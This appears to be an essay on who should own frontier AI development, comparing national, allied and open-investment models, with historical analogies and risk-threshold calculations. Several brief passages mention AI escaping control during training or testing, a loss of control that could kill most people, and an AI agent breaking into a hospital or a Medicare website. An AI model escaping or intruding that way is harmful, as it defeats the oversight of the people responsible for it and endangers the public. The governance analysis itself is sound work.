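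On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department can keep excluding Claude, but the Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

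Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company has not given in. On October 8 it announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or arm drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

### What a state laboratory could have refused

Anthropic could refuse because it had a contract to negotiate, revenue from other customers and a right to sue. The director of a state laboratory would have none of these. An agency within the executive branch cannot normally sue the president, and the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The director could object in private, complain to Congress where the law allowed it, or resign.

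American scientists tried these options in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and some of them called it a potential weapon of genocide. Three months later, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. By 1954 the Commission's chairman was Lewis Strauss, who had championed the bomb. That year the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges.

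Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department either. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But having several suppliers may preserve some limits. OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how much these terms restrict the armed forces. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, and in an internal memo Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

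Congress could settle the matter by writing both limits into law. The limits would then bind the armed forces no matter who supplied the model, and a state laboratory could refuse an order that broke them. Without such a law, national ownership would remove a supplier's power to refuse and add no other safeguard.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

A weapon intended for foreigners can also kill its owner's citizens. In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. A military laboratory there was working with the bacteria, although the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, seized the hospital records.

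The biologist Matthew Meselson had earlier found the official story plausible. In 1992 Russia let him and several colleagues investigate. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead, read the dates on gravestones, and used an official list of victims whose families had received compensation. Two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

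In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The laboratory probably released less than a gram of spores. Most of the city lay to the north, so many more people could have died if the wind had blown from the south.

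Doctors did not recognise anthrax until an autopsy more than a week after the leak. They then gave antibiotics and vaccine to people in the area. A prompt warning from the laboratory would have let them treat patients sooner, but the laboratory could not have issued one without admitting what it was making. A private company might also have lied about a leak, but it could not have sent the secret police to collect the evidence, as the state did.

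### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had a biological weapons programme until November 1969, when President Nixon renounced it after a six-month review. He ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. His decision is the best evidence that a state owner can end a dangerous programme by itself. Nixon needed neither a new law nor a shareholder buyout.

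President Nixon warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had strategic reasons to give them up. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, so generals had little use for them. The United States did not need them for deterrence, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Germs are also cheap, so if the American programme had shown how well they worked, poorer countries could have copied it and gained the power to kill on a scale that only nuclear states then had.

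Public opinion mattered too. Americans were protesting against the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. Nixon restricted weapons less when the armed forces considered them more useful. He promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile, and he went on using herbicides and tear gas.

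The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States did not restart its own, since it could still rely on nuclear deterrence. Nixon had little to lose by falling behind in germ warfare. A president who thinks the winner of the race for advanced AI wins everything has no substitute comparable to nuclear deterrence. He might more easily give up one use of AI, such as designing new pathogens, because it would endanger his own country and add little to its power.

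Even this renunciation was not fully carried out. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison after Nixon ordered its destruction. If a few officials could hide poison from their own president, a national owner of AI might struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

### What state custody of nuclear weapons achieved

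People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often point out that no private company may own a bomb. States have controlled access to these weapons well. Two people must be present whenever anyone handles an American nuclear weapon, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons kept in Europe. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986, and there is no confirmed case of a thief or terrorist getting hold of one.

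Safeguards on weapons sometimes fail. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear missiles across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. Knowledge has been harder to guard than warheads. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran a Pakistani state laboratory, supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs and equipment for enriching uranium. AI models are more like Khan's designs than like warheads, because someone can copy a model's files and leave the original in place.

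The governments that tightly controlled access to their nuclear warheads still built tens of thousands of them, because each wanted to be able to destroy the other. About 12,000 remain. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, as soot blocked sunlight and harvests failed. The two countries have about 500 million people, so most of the deaths would be in other countries.

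## Owners wider than one nation

The countries that would suffer most of those deaths have no say over the American or Russian arsenal. A national owner of frontier AI could put foreigners in the same position. It would have more reason to count their losses if they or their governments owned part of the developer, or if the owner had to pay for harm abroad.

### A project run by several democracies

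Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a detailed plan for joint ownership, which its author calls tentative. The plan is based on Intelsat, an organization of governments that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with which it already shares intelligence. The other founders would be the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry. All nine would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

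The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a system and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could stop a deployment.

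Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for limiting the allies' influence to a few decisions, because this would gain most of the benefits of an international project while making the project quicker to run and easier for Washington to accept.

### How much risk a coalition would accept

Suppose the invented state from earlier sections shares ownership with allies, and together they would receive half of the world's gain and suffer 15 percent of the world's loss.

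| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Acceptable risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state alone | 25 | 400 | 5.9 |
| The coalition, weighing all its members equally | 50 | 1,500 | 3.2 |
| The allies alone | 25 | 1,100 | 2.2 |
| The whole world | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Including the allies doubles the gain but almost quadruples the loss, so the coalition accepts less risk than the leading state would acting alone. At a risk of 4 percent, the leading state would go ahead but the coalition would stop. At 3 percent, the coalition would also go ahead, even though the expected loss to the whole world would be three times the expected gain.

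The 3.2 percent figure applies only if the coalition gives every member's losses equal weight, and its voting rules may prevent that. A state with 52 percent of the votes could run the project as if its allies had never joined, and accept 5.9 percent. If the allies can refuse, nothing goes ahead above 2.2 percent. Forethought's plan combines the two arrangements, since the United States would control daily work and the allies could block a deployment. The allies' power to block deployment is too limited if the danger is loss of control, because a system could escape earlier, during training or testing. The plan partly addresses this by requiring two-thirds of the votes for a general policy on safe development.

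The risk a coalition would accept also depends on its size. Forethought's nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's people and roughly 43 percent of its economic output. With a gain of 43 and a loss of 900, they would accept a risk of up to 4.6 percent, about halfway between the risks the leading state and the larger coalition would accept.

Giving away some of its gain would also make the coalition more careful. If it gave a tenth to other countries, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 3.2 to 2.9 percent. It would have to give away 35 of its 50 units of gain to be as careful as the world would want.

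A project open to every country could come closer to the world's 1.0 percent, but Forethought doubts that the United States would give up so much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that including everyone may matter less than it seems. If AI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and the worst outcome would be rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

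That comparison makes sense for someone who wants many moral views to shape the future, but it is a poor guide to harm. If a coalition with 15 percent of the world's people counts only its own people, it leaves out 85 percent of the deaths in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Forethought also limits the argument to a very fast takeoff and does not claim that a coalition of democracies is best overall.

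### Allies without a vote

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. The partners would start with one jointly funded computing cluster. If it succeeded, they would draw in private developers by giving the project first claim on the best chips.

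Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The rankings, which are judgements, put the allied project first for safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, the national project first for security against theft, and the private project first only for feasibility. Belfield also argues that companies do not have to internalize the risks they create, "unlike a national or Allied project". That claim is too generous to national projects, which may internalize only their own citizens' losses.

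The allied project might not count all of its members' losses either. Belfield expects Washington to notify and consult its allies but make the decisions itself, so an ally that disliked a test could only complain or leave. Leaving is a serious threat while the project still needs chips, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The threat weakens once the data centres have their chips and the system is nearly finished, which may be when the allies have most to fear.

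Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the atomic bomb. Forethought's plan is meant to prevent a repeat. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, if engineers could make that work.

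### The rival outside

Neither coalition would end the race with China. Belfield considers a joint project with China infeasible and undesirable because of the risk of espionage. Forethought would let China join later as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China only agreed to stop training frontier models, its share of the equity reserved for such countries would be just under 1 percent. It could also buy access to the project's systems. The members would promise not to use AI against China's sovereignty, but a government that expects the winner to dominate the world would probably want a stronger assurance.

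A coalition would be under nearly as much pressure to race as a single state. In the earlier example, where each project carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the state joined a rival's race once its harm from losing exceeded 13 percent of its harm from a catastrophe. The coalition's threshold is 15 percent. The coalition counts more harm from an accident than the state does, but it also counts more harm from a defeat, because every member would suffer, so the two harms grow almost together.

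A longer lead might help more. Belfield expects the allies to have one because they make most of the advanced chips, and thinks they could use it for testing. Belfield also argues that China would have less to fear from a coalition, since an American president would struggle to secretly persuade several governments to support a surprise attack. But Chinese officials might care more that nearly every country able to make advanced chips had joined together to keep them from China. Intelsat is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded with their own satellite network, Intersputnik, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*.

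### What shared control would cost

Joint decisions take time, and Forethought warns that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project or make its managers incompetent enough to lose control of their AI. The harm a veto does depends on what it blocks. Letting several governments block a deployment does little damage if no rival is close, but letting them block an emergency shutdown could be disastrous. If each government can shut the project down alone, however, one of them might use that power to win a trade dispute. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which several countries would each send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. A large enough group of countries could then halt the work, but no single country could.

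Adding partners also adds people who could leak secrets. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the Manhattan Project's most damaging spy. Belfield would therefore put the computers in the United States under American guard. The United States could seize them more easily there, so Forethought would spread them out. This would make the allies safer from a US seizure, but their security services would have more buildings to guard against theft.

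A single project would also concentrate power more than several regulated companies would. Forethought expects a coalition to pose less of that danger than a purely American project, because the other members could resist an American government that turned authoritarian. Its argument for admitting only democracies at first rests partly on a survey of 24 countries. Overall, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

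The largest obstacle is that the United States may refuse. Forethought hopes that allies could persuade it by sharing the cost and, if necessary, by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. It concedes that such threats are far outside what anyone would expect today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close. President Trump may already believe something like this, judging by his remarks in November, but he concluded that the United States should win the race.

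### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom wants to leave frontier AI with companies and let foreigners buy shares in them, which he calls open global investment. In his fullest example, an American company named AGI Corp sells shares with one vote each to anyone in the world. The company might reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes for its founders, or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. No country could own more than perhaps 20 percent. The US government would keep regulating AGI Corp but would promise not to nationalize it.

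He argues that this would be fairer than an American takeover, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For an AI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96. Nationalization is more unequal on this measure, but most of humanity would own almost nothing in either case.

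Foreign ownership would make AGI Corp safer for foreigners only if their votes reflected how an accident could harm them. Bostrom suggests that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that the company would pay unusual attention to interests other than profit. He offers no evidence for this, and whether it happens depends on who casts the votes.

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund owns a tenth of the private firm in the earlier examples. The firm's owners together count a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, so the fund's share is a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.5. If the fund's managers look only at returns, they accept a risk of 28.6 percent, like every other shareholder. If they also have orders to protect the country's citizens, who would receive 1 unit of the world's gain and suffer 100 units of its loss, they count a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 100.5, and accept a risk of 1.2 percent.

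Many votes belong to investors of the first kind. Bostrom notes that three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. They invest other people's savings to earn a return. They might worry about some harm to outsiders, because a fund that owns shares in every industry loses money if an AI accident closes banks and factories. But they would count deaths only as far as they reduced profits, and a disaster in a poor country with few listed companies would cost them little.

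A saver in Jakarta who owns ten shares would certainly count her own death as a harm. But she could not change the result of a vote, so she has little reason to read safety reports. Her poorer neighbours probably own no shares.

State investors sometimes put ethics before profit. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, refused for years to own companies that make tobacco or nuclear weapons. But in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions, partly because ministers feared that the rules would force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies. Selling would not have made those companies more careful, since someone else would have bought the shares and their voting rights.

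Foreigners may gain more from AGI Corp being a company than from owning part of it, because their governments could regulate it and, as a last resort, seize any data centres it had built on their territory.

Shares might also make a rival slightly less anxious to win. If Chinese investors owned a fifth of AGI Corp, China would profit from an American success. Bostrom admits that this would not be enough to make China stop today. Chinese officials would also have to trust Washington to keep paying the dividends, and in 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine.

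### Paying for what falls from the sky

A state could own a developer outright and still count harm to foreigners if it had to pay for that harm. Governments have accepted such a duty for satellites. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state that launches a satellite is "absolutely liable" for any damage it does on the ground, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The convention does not cover the launching state's own citizens, so the losses it makes the state pay for are those a selfish national owner would otherwise leave out.

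A claim proceeds as follows.

1. The victims' government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. It does not have to go to the launching state's courts first, so immunity from lawsuits is no obstacle.

2. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can call for a commission of three. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the third together.

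3. The commission sets a sum that would put the victims back in the condition they were in before the damage. Its decision binds the launching state only if both sides have agreed that it should.

States that launch a satellite together are each liable for all the damage it causes. A similar rule for an AI project run jointly by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would let a country harmed by the project, such as Indonesia, claim the full amount from Japan or the Netherlands if the United States refused to pay. Those two governments would then have a financial reason to check how carefully the Americans ran their tests.

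The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the convention during the Cold War, so rivals can agree to pay for accidents. But the negotiations lasted from 1963 to 1972, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space.

### What Canada collected

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet government had given Canada no warning and took months to supply useful information about the reactor. Radioactive debris fell over 124,000 square kilometres, according to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*. Canadian and American teams worked until October but recovered only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some could have killed anyone who handled them, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between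 Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70 because it left out wages and equipment that it would have paid for anyway. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability. The payment was about half of the claim and 21 percent of the cost.

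Paying for even 21 percent of the damage could change an owner's decision. In an earlier example, a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, all of it abroad, and a state that gave foreigners no weight accepted any risk short of certainty. If that state expected to pay for 21 percent of the damage, it would count a loss of 210 units and accept a risk of up to 10.6 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for the private firm.

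Other victims might do worse than Canada, which was rich, belonged to NATO and could prove where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the satellite was theirs. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital may leave no such clear evidence of its origin. Australia learned from OpenAI whose agent had entered its Medicare website. A treaty for AI would also need a broader definition of damage, since the space convention covers deaths, injuries, illness and property but does not mention stolen data.

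### When nobody is left to pay

A government can raise taxes, so it can pay for a much larger disaster than a company can, but not without limit. Suppose the United States could raise $10 trillion, about a third of its yearly output, for foreign victims over several decades. It could pay in full for $1 trillion of damage abroad, but only half of $20 trillion and 5 percent of $200 trillion. Past its limit, a state is judgment-proof in the same way as a bankrupt company. The space convention has no fund to cover the shortfall.

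If a loss of control killed most people, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Officials would know this in advance, so the promise to pay would give them no reason to be careful. A duty to pay is therefore most useful against moderate harms abroad, the kind that a national takeover was most likely to make worse. Foreigners would have to rely on the owner's fear for its own citizens for protection against extinction.

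The state could instead pay before it takes the risk, as Trout proposed for private developers. Suppose a test carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would do 9,600 units of harm abroad. The state would owe foreigners 96 units before it began. Success would gain it only 25 units, so it would cancel the test. A state that always paid in advance would accept a risk of at most 0.25 percent. It would be more careful than the world as a whole, because it would pay for all the harm but keep only a quarter of the gain. Other countries could reasonably ask for less, or share the cost of projects that would benefit them.

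No authority could make a powerful state pay, and the state and the foreigners would also have to agree on the risk of its test. A government that put the risk at 0.1 percent would offer 9.6 units, while foreigners who put it at 20 percent, Yoshua Bengio's figure for AI in general, would ask for 1,920.
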